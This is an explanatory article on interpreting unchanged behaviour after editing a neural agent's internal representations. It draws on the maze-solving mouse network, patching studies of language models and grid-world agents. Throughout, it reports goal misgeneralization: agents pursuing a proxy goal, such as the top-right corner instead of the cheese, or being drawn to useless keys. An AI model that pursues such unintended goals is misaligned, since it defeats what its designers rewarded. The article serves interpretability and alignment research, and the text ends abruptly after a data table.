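# Interpreting unchanged behaviour after editing an AI agent's representation of the world

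## What a representation edit tests, and what an unchanged action leaves open

An AI agent is a program that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Most current agents run on neural networks, whose goals no programmer writes into the code. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings until the network's actions score well, and researchers then have to work out what goal, if any, the trained network pursues. Watching the agent provides some evidence, but two different goals may lead to the same actions in every situation anyone has tried. To tell such goals apart, researchers need to test the agent in new situations or look inside the network.

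In a representation edit, a researcher changes a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, so that they encode a different value of some fact about the world, such as an object's location. The researcher then observes what the agent does. If it acts on the new value, the fact probably matters to what it is doing. Often, though, the agent's behaviour does not differ measurably from its behaviour without the edit, a result called a null effect. Sometimes a null effect occurs because the agent's goal has nothing to do with the fact, but drawing that conclusion requires assumptions about the edit, the network and the measurement, any of which may be false.

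### A network that solves mazes

The running example is a small network that steers a mouse through mazes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used it to study cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one rewarded in training. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the idea for such a task came from Hubinger in 2019. The mouse is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which during training is always in the top-right corner of the maze, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earn the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained agents while they varied the cheese's position within a larger region around the corner, and these agents still used location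 as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these later agents, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters all over an image). It takes a 64×64 colour picture of the maze and outputs probabilities for five actions (a step in one of four directions, or no step). It has no memory, so each action depends only on the current picture, and an edit at one step does not persist inside the network at the next unless the researcher repeats it.

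When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, this mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the corner start out the same and then divide at a fork, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. It is a good example of a decision point, a situation in which rival hypotheses about the goal predict different actions. In 5,239 runs that had such a fork and in which the cheese was outside the region where it had been placed during training, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Its choice was not random, since a simple statistical model predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances (cheese to corner, fork to cheese in a straight line, and fork to cheese along the path), compared with 71.4% for always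 guessing "cheese".

So the network seems to pursue different goals in different mazes, and even that may be too simple. In their blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the same researchers say they expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and dismissed the mazes that fitted neither as exceptions. They later decided that this was a mistake and that the goals were richer than those two. An edit can help settle the narrower question of whether the mouse's choice at a given fork depends on where the network represents the cheese as being.

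### How activations encode a fact, and how researchers read and change it

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers from the previous layer into new numbers, called activations. Activations encode a fact when they vary with it in some regular way. The blog post gives a toy example with two activations, which are (1, 3) when cheese is in the picture and (0, 2) when it isn't. In the real network, the layer that Mini and colleagues examined has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid that corresponds to the layout of the maze. They looked through these grids and found 11 channels that track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, positive numbers appear where the cheese is and move when it moves.

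Few networks offer such a readable map. The usual tool is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read a fact off a network's activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method. The researcher runs the network on many inputs for which the value of the fact is known, records the activations, trains the probe to predict the value from them, and scores its predictions. In its simplest form a probe computes a weighted sum,

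score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where the h's are activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. For the toy network the weights (1, 0) and the constant −0.5 are enough. The score is 0.5 with cheese and −0.5 without, so its sign gives the answer.

Mini and colleagues changed the encoded location of the cheese in two ways. The simpler was to set a single activation in channel 55 to a large positive value, +5.5, at the place where they wanted the network to register cheese. The other was patching, which replaces activations in one run with those recorded in another, here on a maze with its cheese elsewhere. They also subtracted a "cheese vector", the activations for a maze with cheese minus those for the maze without it. In the toy case this vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1), and subtracting it from (1, 3) gives (0, 2), the activations without cheese. In the real network the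 subtraction is only approximate, because they computed the vector with the mouse at its starting square and then applied it wherever the mouse went.

Each of these edits is made at an edit site, which can be a layer, a channel or, in a language model, a token position (a place in the text the model is processing). The choice of site affects what the result means. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), the interpretation of a patching result depends on the source and target of the activations, the location, the range of tokens and the measure of behaviour.

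Editing a representation does change behaviour in some networks, which is why it is of interest when an edit leaves behaviour unchanged. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activations. When they flipped one tile in that internal board from "yours" to "mine", the network's next-move predictions fitted the altered board. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), the language model Qwen3.5-9B predicted sequences generated by a hidden random process. When the researchers replaced the model's encoded estimate of the hidden state with another one, its predictions typically moved towards the injected estimate. Injecting a random estimate produced no such shift.

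### Why a readable fact may go unused

Suppose the later layers of the toy network use only the second activation, and the mouse goes to the cheese whenever that activation is above 2.5. A researcher who trusts the probe changes the first activation from 1 to 0. The activations are now (0, 3), and the probe's output is "no cheese". The edit was a complete success by the probe's measure, but the mouse still walks to the cheese. The mouse's action does depend on whether there is cheese, but the edit changed only a copy of that information that the later layers never use.

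Belinkov attributes the problem to training the probe after the network and on a different task. A good score therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it. He cites experiments in which a property had the same value in every training example, making it useless for the network's own task, yet a probe could still learn to read it. Others found that probes can extract a fair amount of information even from networks with randomised parameters.

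Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features that matter to a probe also affect the model's behaviour. They used a probe that reads truth and falsehood from the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and split those activations into many features. Removing sets of features that mattered to both the probe and the model's own true-or-false answer flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the size of the set. Removing features that ranked high for the probe alone changed the probe's reading the most, but flipped only about 6% of the answers. Removing random features flipped 1%. An experimenter who picked features by their weight in the probe would therefore have seen the probe's reading shift while the behaviour hardly changed. The result covers only one model on one task, and the probe-only features did have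 a small effect.

Representation edits are partly a response to this weakness of probes. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes "causal probing", in which researchers use a probe to remove or alter a property inside the network and then measure how the network's predictions change. This tests whether the network uses the property, but the toy example shows that the choice of what to edit can reintroduce the same weakness.

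### The premises behind the inference

The reasoning from a null effect to a conclusion about the goal has more steps than it seems to. An edit should change behaviour if all of the following are true:

1. The goal depends on the fact. In the maze, the mouse is heading for the cheese, wherever that is.
2. The edited fact calls for another action. The new cheese location lies down a different branch from the old one.
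3. The edit altered what the agent represents. The activations that later layers use now encode the new location.
4. Nothing restored the old value before the network chose its action.
5. The agent can act on the new value. The branch is open, and the later layers can turn the new location into a step towards it.
6. The measure can register the change.

If behaviour does not change, at least one of the six premises is false. We cannot deduce which one from this alone, so we cannot conclude that the first premise, the only one about the goal, is false.

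Philosophers of science call this Duhem's problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that a hypothesis yields a prediction only together with many background assumptions, so a failed prediction counts against the whole group without showing which member is wrong. In the entry's example, astronomers saw Uranus stray from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. They later postulated another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but they never found it, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

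As a rough illustration, suppose an experimenter is 90% sure of each of premises 2 to 6, the premises are independent, and the failure of any one would hide the effect. The chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. This is the experiment's test sensitivity, the probability that it would show an effect if the goal did depend on the fact. The experiment would therefore miss a real dependence about four times in ten, even though the experimenter has good reason to trust each premise.

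Yetman first proposes that if altering an internal state makes no difference to the related behaviour, the state plays no part in producing it. He then qualifies this, because behaviour can have several causes that are each sufficient alone. If a grease fire and a lightning strike both set a house alight, preventing one of them will not save the house. His remedy is to run the model again on the same inputs and test the possible causes in turn. This is sound, but it covers only the causes an experimenter thinks of testing. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) looked for the internal source of a failure in language models and found no local one. It correctly treats an unsuccessful search as ruling out only the interventions that the researchers tried.

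### Six explanations for an unchanged action

**Irrelevance to the goal.** If premise 1 is false, the obvious reading of the null effect is right, and the action does not depend on the edited fact. The mouse is heading for the corner and would do so wherever the cheese was. But a fact that is irrelevant to one decision can matter to the next, as the mouse's changing choices suggest.

**Override by other copies.** Premise 4 can fail if the network holds a redundant copy of the information that the researcher left unedited, if it derives the original value again from unedited input (recomputation), or if other components change their output in response to the edit and offset it (self-repair). *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports self-repair in GPT-2-small, an early language model, on a task where it has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. When the researchers removed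 the components that normally supply the name, backup components roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68, and the margin in favour of the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. An experimenter who looked only at that margin might have concluded that the removed components did very little. Such redundancy also occurs outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that removing one block generally does little harm in residual networks, a common design in which information can bypass individual layers.

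An edit can leave behaviour unchanged because it is too weak. The later layers of the toy network respond when the second activation crosses 2.5, so an edit that lowers it from 3 to 2.6 goes in the right direction but changes nothing. A stronger edit could cross the threshold, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a trade-off in which more powerful interventions may also damage other information in the network. It is then hard to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from the edited fact or from the damage.

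**Wrong content or wrong site.** A strong edit can still fail premise 3 if it encodes something other than the intended value, or if it writes the right value where later layers do not read it, as in the toy example. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) studies networks that simulate how an environment develops. It requires an edit to produce the whole intended course of events, not just change an immediate readout, and to leave unrelated information unchanged.

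Premises 2 and 5 concern the situation and the agent's means of acting, either of which may prevent the decision from responding to an edit. If the old and new cheese locations are both down the left-hand branch, a mouse that wants cheese turns left either way. The obstacle may also be inside the agent. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's belief about its situation, its preferences over outcomes, and the mechanism that turns the two into an action. That mechanism can fail while the belief and preferences are in order, and in the paper's experiments, editing easily readable representations gave only limited control over the action.

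A researcher who records only the most probable action can miss an edit's effect. Suppose an edit lowers the probability that the mouse turns towards the old cheese location from 0.95 to 0.60. That turn is still the most probable action, so the researcher will report no change.

### The order of checks

All six explanations predict the same null effect, so the experimenter needs other evidence to distinguish them, and it makes sense to start with the evidence that is easiest to collect.

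The experimenter checks the situation first, because this requires no access to the network's internals. They pick a decision point and run a world-change control, which means changing the fact in the agent's actual input, for example by moving the cheese in the maze picture. If the mouse still takes the same turn, editing its representation of the cheese had little chance of redirecting it there.

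Next, the experimenter measures whether behaviour stayed the same. They also use a positive control, an intervention known to change the action, to confirm that the procedure can detect an effect.

The third check concerns the edit's strength and content. It helps to compare the edit with two controls. A same-value control inserts activations from another situation where the fact has the same value, and a random control applies an edit of the same size in a random direction.

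It is worth searching for redundant copies, recomputation and self-repair only after the earlier checks. This step takes the most work, because the other copies could be almost anywhere in the network, and the work is wasted if the edit never took hold at its own site. Irrelevance to the goal is the last explanation to consider, and it becomes the better one to the extent that the earlier checks could have detected one of the others and did not.

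## Choosing situations in which the edited fact should change the decision

Before editing anything, an experimenter can check whether the new value of the fact calls for a different action from the old one. If it doesn't, the agent will act the same way even if the edit works, and the experimenter will learn nothing about its goal. This check doesn't require access to the network, only a clear statement of what the agent would do under each hypothesis about its goal.

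### Predictions that do not overlap

For each hypothesis, the experimenter lists the best actions, including ties, under the old value and under the new one. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that runs on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The agent reads a text map of a small grid and moves one square at a time towards a goal square. They wanted to patch activations between two versions of a grid that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and they kept only pairs with no best action in common. The agent also had to choose a best action in both versions without any patching.

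It's easy to choose, without noticing, a situation in which the edited fact shouldn't change the decision. For example, a piece of cheese might be at (5,4) on a 5×5 grid, with columns numbered from the left and rows from the bottom. One hypothesis is that the agent heads for the cheese, and the other is that it heads for the top-right corner, (5,5). The experimenter plans to edit the agent's representation so that the cheese appears to be at (5,1).

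Suppose the agent starts at (1,3), on the left edge, with walls directly above and below it. The only way out is to the right, so going right is the best first move toward both the corner and the cheese, wherever the cheese is. Even a perfect edit will leave the first move unchanged.

Even without the walls, the edit may not change the agent's move. Going up or right brings the agent closer to (5,4), and going down or right brings it closer to (5,1). An agent that tends to go right when two moves are equally good will therefore do so with and without the edit.

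If the agent starts at (5,3) instead, the old cheese location is directly above it and the new one directly below. An agent whose goal is the cheese should go up without the edit and down with it, while an agent whose goal is the corner should go up in both cases.

| Starting square | Best first moves, cheese at (5,4) | Best first moves, cheese at (5,1) | Best first moves to the corner | What an unchanged first move shows |
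|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,3), walls above and below | right | right | right | nothing about the goal |
| (1,3), no walls | up, right | down, right | up, right | very little |
| (5,3), no walls | up | down | up | evidence against the cheese goal, if the edit worked |

Okcu and colleagues use a quantity from decision theory that turns this rule into a number. It is the expected value of perfect state information, or how much better an agent would do on average if it learned the true state before acting:

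I = E[maxₐ v(s, a)] − maxₐ E[v(s, a)].

Here v(s, a) is the value of the square that action a leads to when the true state is s, and E is an average over the states the agent considers possible. They apply it to an agent's uncertainty, but it works just as well for the two values in an edit. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be at (5,4) or (5,1), and let the value of a square be minus the number of steps to the cheese. An agent at (5,3) that knows where the cheese is will be 0 or 1 steps from it after moving, an average of 0.5. An agent that doesn't know will be 1.5 steps away on average, whether it goes up or down. So I = −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1 step. At (1,3), I is zero with or without the walls, because going right is among the best moves in both cases. In general, I is zero exactly when the same action is among the best in every possible state.

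The calculation is only as accurate as the values used in it. Okcu and colleagues inferred theirs from the agent's choices, and the fitted values predicted 45.2% of held-out actions after the model had reasoned, compared with about 25% for guessing among four actions. An experimenter with a definite hypothesis about the agent's goal can take the values from that hypothesis instead.

Suitable situations can be scarcer than they look. Mini and colleagues needed 10,000 random mazes to get their 5,239 runs. In some of the mazes they discarded, the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so a mouse seeking either one takes the same path.

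The agent must also be able to reach the goal in both versions, which is why Arghal and colleagues required it to choose a best action in each before patching. In their most heavily walled grids, which have no loops, the agent chose a best action only 66.6% of the time. If an agent can't reach an object that really is at the new location, editing its representation to put the object there probably won't get the agent there either.

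### The world-change control

Lists of best actions come from the experimenter's hypothesis, and the real agent may not behave as any hypothesis predicts. The world-change control tests the agent directly by changing the fact in its actual input and checking whether it switches to an action that the new value calls for.

Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, ran a large experiment of this kind on networks that control robot arms. One of them, OpenVLA, takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a movement. The researchers kept the image and the robot's position fixed and changed only the object to pick up, for example from a black bowl to a ramekin. To decide how large a difference in movement should count, they reworded instructions without changing their meaning and set a threshold that only 5% of these rewordings exceeded. Of 600 changes of object, 6.8% exceeded it, so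 asking for a different object affected the movement only slightly more often than rewording the same request did.

A low figure like this could also come from a poor choice of situations. If the bowl and the ramekin lie in the same direction, the first movement will be the same for both, as in the grid example. Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis on objects that were well apart and got the same overall result for OpenVLA. Another network, Octo, changed its movement in 42.7% of the same 600 cases, which shows that the procedure can detect a dependence.

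The world-change control and a representation edit together have four possible outcomes. In the table, an action "follows" a change if it becomes one that suits the new value. Switching to an unrelated action doesn't count.

| | Action follows the representation edit | Action does not follow the representation edit |
|---|---|---|
| Action follows the input change | Behaviour depends on the fact in this situation, and the edit reached activations that guide it. | Behaviour depends on the fact, or on something that changed along with it in the input. The edit probably failed, or something overrode it. |
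| Action does not follow the input change | The edit had an effect that the fact itself does not have. It may have damaged the network or written a stronger signal than any real input produces. | The fact does not affect this decision. The goal may not depend on it, something else may outweigh it, or the agent may be unable to perceive it or act on it. |

Experimenters are most likely to draw the wrong conclusion from results in the top-right cell. Arghal and colleagues' agent belongs there because it moved correctly when the goal square really changed place but never changed its action when they patched a single layer. The world-change control shows that the agent's action depends on the goal's location, so the patching result is a reason to examine the edit rather than evidence that the agent ignores that location. Results can also fall between the cells, as in the maze network, where moving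 the real cheese steers the mouse more reliably than editing the channels that track it.

OpenVLA belongs in the bottom-right cell. Preliminary patching by Jin and colleagues had little effect. The control suggests that the instruction had little influence on the movement to begin with; without that control, a researcher might have blamed a weak edit. Simple probes could read the requested object from OpenVLA's activations, so the information wasn't missing. The network also made nearly the same movement as before for 92.7% of invalid instructions, which included blank and impossible ones. The scene seems to determine most of what the arm does, though Jin and colleagues don't claim to have found the internal cause.

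The bottom-left cell should make an experimenter suspicious. If the mouse ignores real cheese down the left-hand branch but turns left after an edit, the experiment shows that the edit can steer the mouse, but not that the mouse was choosing its route by the location of the cheese.

### Limits of changing the input

Changing one fact in the input usually changes others. When a researcher moves the cheese, its distance from the mouse changes, both along the path and in a straight line, and so does its distance from the corner. The mouse may be responding to any of these. Mini and colleagues illustrate the problem with two mazes. The fork is the same straight-line distance from the cheese in both, and the same distance from the corner, but the path to the cheese is much longer in one. The mouse was far less likely to go for the cheese in that maze. However, lengthening the path without changing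 the other distances requires different walls, so even this careful comparison changes more than one thing.

This is why the top-right cell of the table includes the possibility that something else changed along with the fact. Suppose the mouse turns left when the cheese moves left, but editing the cheese's encoded location has no effect. The edit may have failed, or the mouse may be reacting to another feature of the picture that moved with the cheese. Jin and colleagues kept the image fixed for a similar reason. If they had changed both the image and the instruction, either could have caused a different movement.

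Moving a goal can also make a task harder, so an agent that then behaves oddly may just be failing. Arghal and colleagues dealt with this by reflecting, rotating or transposing the whole grid, or by swapping the agent's starting square with the goal. All four changes keep the shortest route the same length. Across 300 pairs of grids, they found no significant difference on any of their performance measures. An experimenter can use these changes to put the goal in a new direction without making it harder to reach, although all but the swap also move the walls.

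Some facts can't be changed in the input alone, because the input doesn't contain them. No pixel in the maze picture marks the top-right corner as the place where the cheese used to be; the network learned that in training. To get activations that would draw the mouse more strongly to the corner, Mini and colleagues had to change the maze so that a square further up became reachable. A similar difficulty arises when an agent has to guess information. If fog hides everything in a grid that the agent hasn't yet seen, the input doesn't show where an unseen goal is, so a researcher can't move the goal in the input without first revealing it. Arghal and colleagues tried a foggy version of their grid but gave it up because the models navigated badly.

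For facts like these, the best available control may be to change the evidence the agent inferred the fact from, such as its earlier observations. But this also changes whatever else the agent inferred from that evidence. A null effect of the edit is then harder to interpret, because the experimenter can't be sure that even a perfect edit would have changed the decision.

### Goals that depend on context

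A situation can be unsuitable for testing a goal even if it has a clear fork and the agent is capable. In the maze network, three distances predict whether the mouse chooses the cheese or the corner. The mouse is less likely to reach the cheese if the cheese is further from the corner, further from the fork along the path, or further from the fork in a straight line. The distance between the cheese and the corner contributes most to the prediction. Without it, accuracy falls from 82.4% to 75.9%, while removing either of the other two lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point.

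In their blog post, Mini and colleagues describe a maze in which the mouse makes a four-square detour to collect cheese close to the corner. In another maze, where the cheese is further from the corner, the mouse won't make a two-square detour. If an experimenter had edited the cheese's location only in mazes like the second, the mouse might have carried on to the corner every time. The experimenter could then have wrongly concluded that the mouse has no interest in cheese, even though it makes a detour for cheese in the first maze.

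The new location matters as much as the old one. When Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of the cheese-tracking channels with those from a maze whose cheese was near the corner, the mouse went to the location those activations encoded. When the activations came from a maze whose cheese was far from the corner, the mouse ignored the encoded location, just as it often ignores real cheese there. The simplest explanation is that the edit worked and the mouse treated the encoded cheese as it would have treated real cheese in the same place. This null effect doesn't show that the edit failed or that the mouse never seeks cheese.

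An experimenter should run the world-change control in the same maze, and with the same two locations, as the edit. It also helps to test in different contexts and report the results separately, for example for cheese near the corner and cheese far from it, because an average over all mazes could hide a strong dependence in some of them.

It's hard to know which features of the context to vary. An earlier analysis by the same team used four distances and predicted the outcome with 83.3% accuracy, against 69.1% for always guessing "cheese". The fourth, the distance from the fork to the corner, had the opposite effect to the one they expected, and they could not explain why. It is also strange that the mouse takes the straight-line distance to the cheese into account, since the whole maze is visible and only the path length affects how soon it can get there. A hypothesis based only on the reward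 would have left this distance out.

### Facts that matter as means, and facts that distract

An action may depend on a fact that matters to the agent only as a means to its final goal. Arghal and colleagues tested this by adding a key to their grids. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to collect the key first. It did so in all 100 runs and always reached the goal. Once the agent has the key, or if the door is already open, changing the key's location should make no difference. An experimenter who edited the location at that point would get a null result, which would not show whether the location affected the agent's behaviour a few steps earlier.

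In another 100 runs there was a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only 2.8% of the agent's moves were non-optimal, but 75% of those went towards the key. Chance alone would have sent some of them that way, and a few pickups may have happened because the key lay on a shortest route. Still, the agent seems to have been somewhat drawn to the key, even though its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

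The strength of this pull is easier to judge on grids with two equally short routes, one of which has a key on it, because picking up the key adds no steps. The agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent indifferent between the routes would do so in about half. The agent might have favoured that route anyway, so Arghal and colleagues also ran it on identical grids without the key. Paired runs with and without the key shared 65.6% of their visited squares on average, which Arghal and colleagues take as a sign that the key changed the agent's behaviour. But the agent chooses its moves partly at random, so two runs on the same grid would also differ. The agent reached the goal slightly less often with the key (71.4% against 75.5%), but the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

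Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress, perhaps from games, and doesn't always suppress the association. A simpler explanation may be that the agent goes for a key because of what it has just read. The prompt for these grids explains at length what keys do and stresses that the agent must collect one before it can open a door. One could test this explanation by giving the useless object a neutral name and leaving out the description of keys.

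An experimenter can find out what role the key plays by varying the door and the cost of a detour. If the key's location affects the agent only when a locked door is in the way, the key is a means to the goal. If the agent regularly makes long detours for keys that open nothing, it's reasonable to call keys one of its goals. The behaviour without a door is somewhere in between. The agent occasionally turns aside for the key but makes only short detours, so "distraction" seems a better word than "goal". No sharp line separates a distraction from a weak goal, so it's more informative to report how often the agent turns aside and how far it goes.

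A weak influence on the decision is also easy to miss. Suppose a perfect edit of the key's location would change the agent's route in 17% of runs. The chance of seeing no change in ten runs would be 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%. With 20 runs, it would fall to about 2%.

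## Measuring whether behaviour really stayed the same

Suppose that at one fork, moving the real cheese makes the mouse take the other branch, but editing the cheese's encoded location seems to do nothing. Whether this is a null effect depends on what the experimenter measured, because one measure can hardly change while another changes a lot. This matters when applying a common rule for patching, which *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) states: if a measure of the output hardly changes when a researcher patches a component, the component is not on a causal path to the difference in output.

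### Actions, probabilities and logits

The simplest measure is the most likely action. Behind it are the scores, called logits, that a network computes for its possible outputs and converts into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, sᵢ − sⱼ = ln(pᵢ/pⱼ), where sᵢ is the logit of output i and pᵢ is its probability. The maze network has 15 outputs for only five actions, so to compare two actions, an experimenter first has to add up the probabilities of the outputs belonging to each action and then take the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums.

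The table compares the earlier example of a drop from 0.95 to 0.60 with two more invented edits. In all three, the mouse is at a fork where it goes either left or right.

| P(left) without the edit | P(left) with the edit | Most likely action | Change in P(left) | Change in logit difference (left minus right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | left both times | −0.35 | −2.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | left both times | −0.009 | −2.3 |
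| 0.55 | 0.45 | changes to right | −0.10 | −0.4 |

The first two edits shift the logits by similar amounts, but the second barely changes the probabilities because the mouse was already almost certain to go left. The third edit has by far the smallest effect on the logits, yet it is the only one that changes the most likely action, because the mouse's top two actions were almost equally likely before the edit.

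Partial shifts like these are common. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the output of a patched run typically lies between those of the two unpatched runs.

Such shifts are even easier to miss when the behaviour is text. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether language models reuse a misleading hint when they explain an answer that the hint produced. If a model always writes the most likely next token, an edit that never changes which token is most likely leaves the text identical, so its measured effect is exactly zero. Eftekharizadeh therefore doesn't accept that zero as evidence of no effect, and also measures next-token probabilities at a fixed position.

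Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight language models and asked each model whether its computation had changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that could be scored, so its answers did not distinguish altered runs from unaltered ones. Its stated confidence did distinguish them to some extent, with a score of 0.647 for telling a randomly chosen altered run from an unaltered one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

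Condensing probabilities can also lose information. Mini and colleagues plot an arrow at each square of the maze, with a horizontal part P(right) − P(left) and a vertical part P(up) − P(down). They point out that different sets of probabilities can produce the same arrow. For example, a mouse that goes left or right with equal probability gets an arrow of length zero, and so does a mouse that always stays put.

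Logit differences are the most sensitive of these measures, but a shift in logits may have no practical consequence. In the second row of the table, for example, the mouse still goes left 99% of the time. The shift is easier to interpret when compared with the one that occurs when the fact really changes. Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the original maze, −2 when the experimenter moves the real cheese, and +2.5 after the edit. The edit has produced (2.5 − 3)/(−2 − 3), or 10%, of the effect of the real change, which is far less than a successful edit should produce.

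This fraction is unreliable if the real change has little effect, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studies a similar ratio, which scores how well a selected part of a network reproduces the behaviour of the whole. A part with a good average score could have very poor scores on individual inputs. The paper attributes the worst scores mostly to inputs on which the behaviour itself was weak, not to a badly chosen part.

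### What researchers learned from patching language models

Much of the advice about measures comes from Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). In one task, a model completed sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then restored the activations from the original sentence in one attention head at a time and measured how far the model returned to "Mary". An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text.

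Earlier researchers had found two heads in GPT-2 small that make the right name less likely. Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they measured the probability of "Mary". That probability was only 0.03 after the replacement, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Restoring a head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as a detection, and this one lowered it by 0.022. The logit difference between the names has no such floor, and it revealed both heads. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer was 0.0005 and measuring it revealed neither head, but the logit difference still revealed both.

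The choice of measure also affected where information seemed to be located. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject's name appeared 4.33 times as important as the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as important when measured by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda, who tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, recommended the logit difference.

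Later work has mostly followed that advice. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both the change in logit difference and the fraction of predictions that changed, and argues that the logit measure better reflects how well a patch worked. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that scores for how well a circuit explains a behaviour depend heavily on such experimental choices. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still describes a logit difference as often more informative than a raw probability.

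A probability near 1 can hide an edit's effect, just as one near 0 can. When Mini and colleagues added the cheese vector to the maze network's activations instead of subtracting it, the probability of moving towards the cheese did not change. They suggest that the network could already detect the cheese perfectly well. But where the mouse was already almost certain to go to the cheese, the probability also had little room to rise, so it would be worth checking whether the logits changed.

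### Whole trajectories

Small changes in an agent's action probabilities can add up over many decisions. If the mouse takes the right step with probability 0.90 at each of 20 squares, it completes the direct path about 12% of the time. If an edit raises the probability to 0.95 at every square, it does so about 36% of the time. The most likely action at each square is unchanged, but the mouse completes the direct path about three times as often.

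To compare paths of different lengths, Mini and colleagues used the geometric mean of the action probabilities along a path:

P_path = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Taking the geometric mean of the step probabilities removes the penalty for longer paths, but it dilutes the effect of a single important decision. Suppose a path has 19 squares where the mouse takes the right step with probability 0.99, and one fork where an edit lowers that probability from 0.95 to 0.05. The geometric mean falls only from 0.99 to 0.85, while the probability of completing the path falls from 78% to 4%.

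Looking only at where the agent ends up can hide an effect of the edit. A mouse may take a wrong turn because of the edit, then turn back and still reach the real cheese. The experimenter should measure the decision at the fork as well as the final outcome, and choose the main measure before seeing the results. Otherwise it is too easy to pick whichever measure gives the preferred answer.

### A change of action and the change the edit calls for

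A changed action counts as following the edit only if it suits the new value. If an edit changes the cheese's encoded location from the left branch to the right one and the mouse stops or turns back, this looks more like damage than a response to the new location.

Suppose an edit changes the most likely action at 30 of 100 forks, but the new action leads to the encoded cheese at only 5 of those 30. The first count shows a large effect and the second shows almost none, so the experimenter needs both. If both are near zero, behaviour stayed much the same. If only the second is near zero, behaviour changed, but the result is weak evidence about the goal because the edit may have disrupted the network.

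The logit difference between the old and new actions measures movement in the expected direction, but it can miss a shift to a third action. A measure over all the actions, such as the total-variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability), catches that shift. This distance does not show the direction of the change, so it can't replace the logit difference.

### The maze resampling experiment

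Mini and colleagues measured the same kind of edit in two ways, and the results suggested very different effect sizes. They wanted to know whether the 11 cheese-tracking channels affect the mouse's behaviour only through the information they carry about the cheese's location. If so, the same-value control, which uses activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place, should make no difference, even if that maze has completely different walls. Activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should change what the mouse does.

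For each of 30 mazes, they computed the action probabilities with the mouse at every free square. They then generated a second maze with the cheese in the same place and a third with the cheese placed at random, recorded the 11 channels in each, and inserted these activations while the network processed the original maze. They averaged the absolute change in the action probabilities over all the squares. As a further comparison, they did the same with 11 other channels chosen at random. In a separate test on 200 mazes, they recorded how often the most likely action changed at the decision square alone.

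| Measure | Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in action probabilities, all squares | 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Average change in action probabilities, all squares | 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Most likely action changed, decision squares only | 11 cheese-tracking channels | 11% | 40% |

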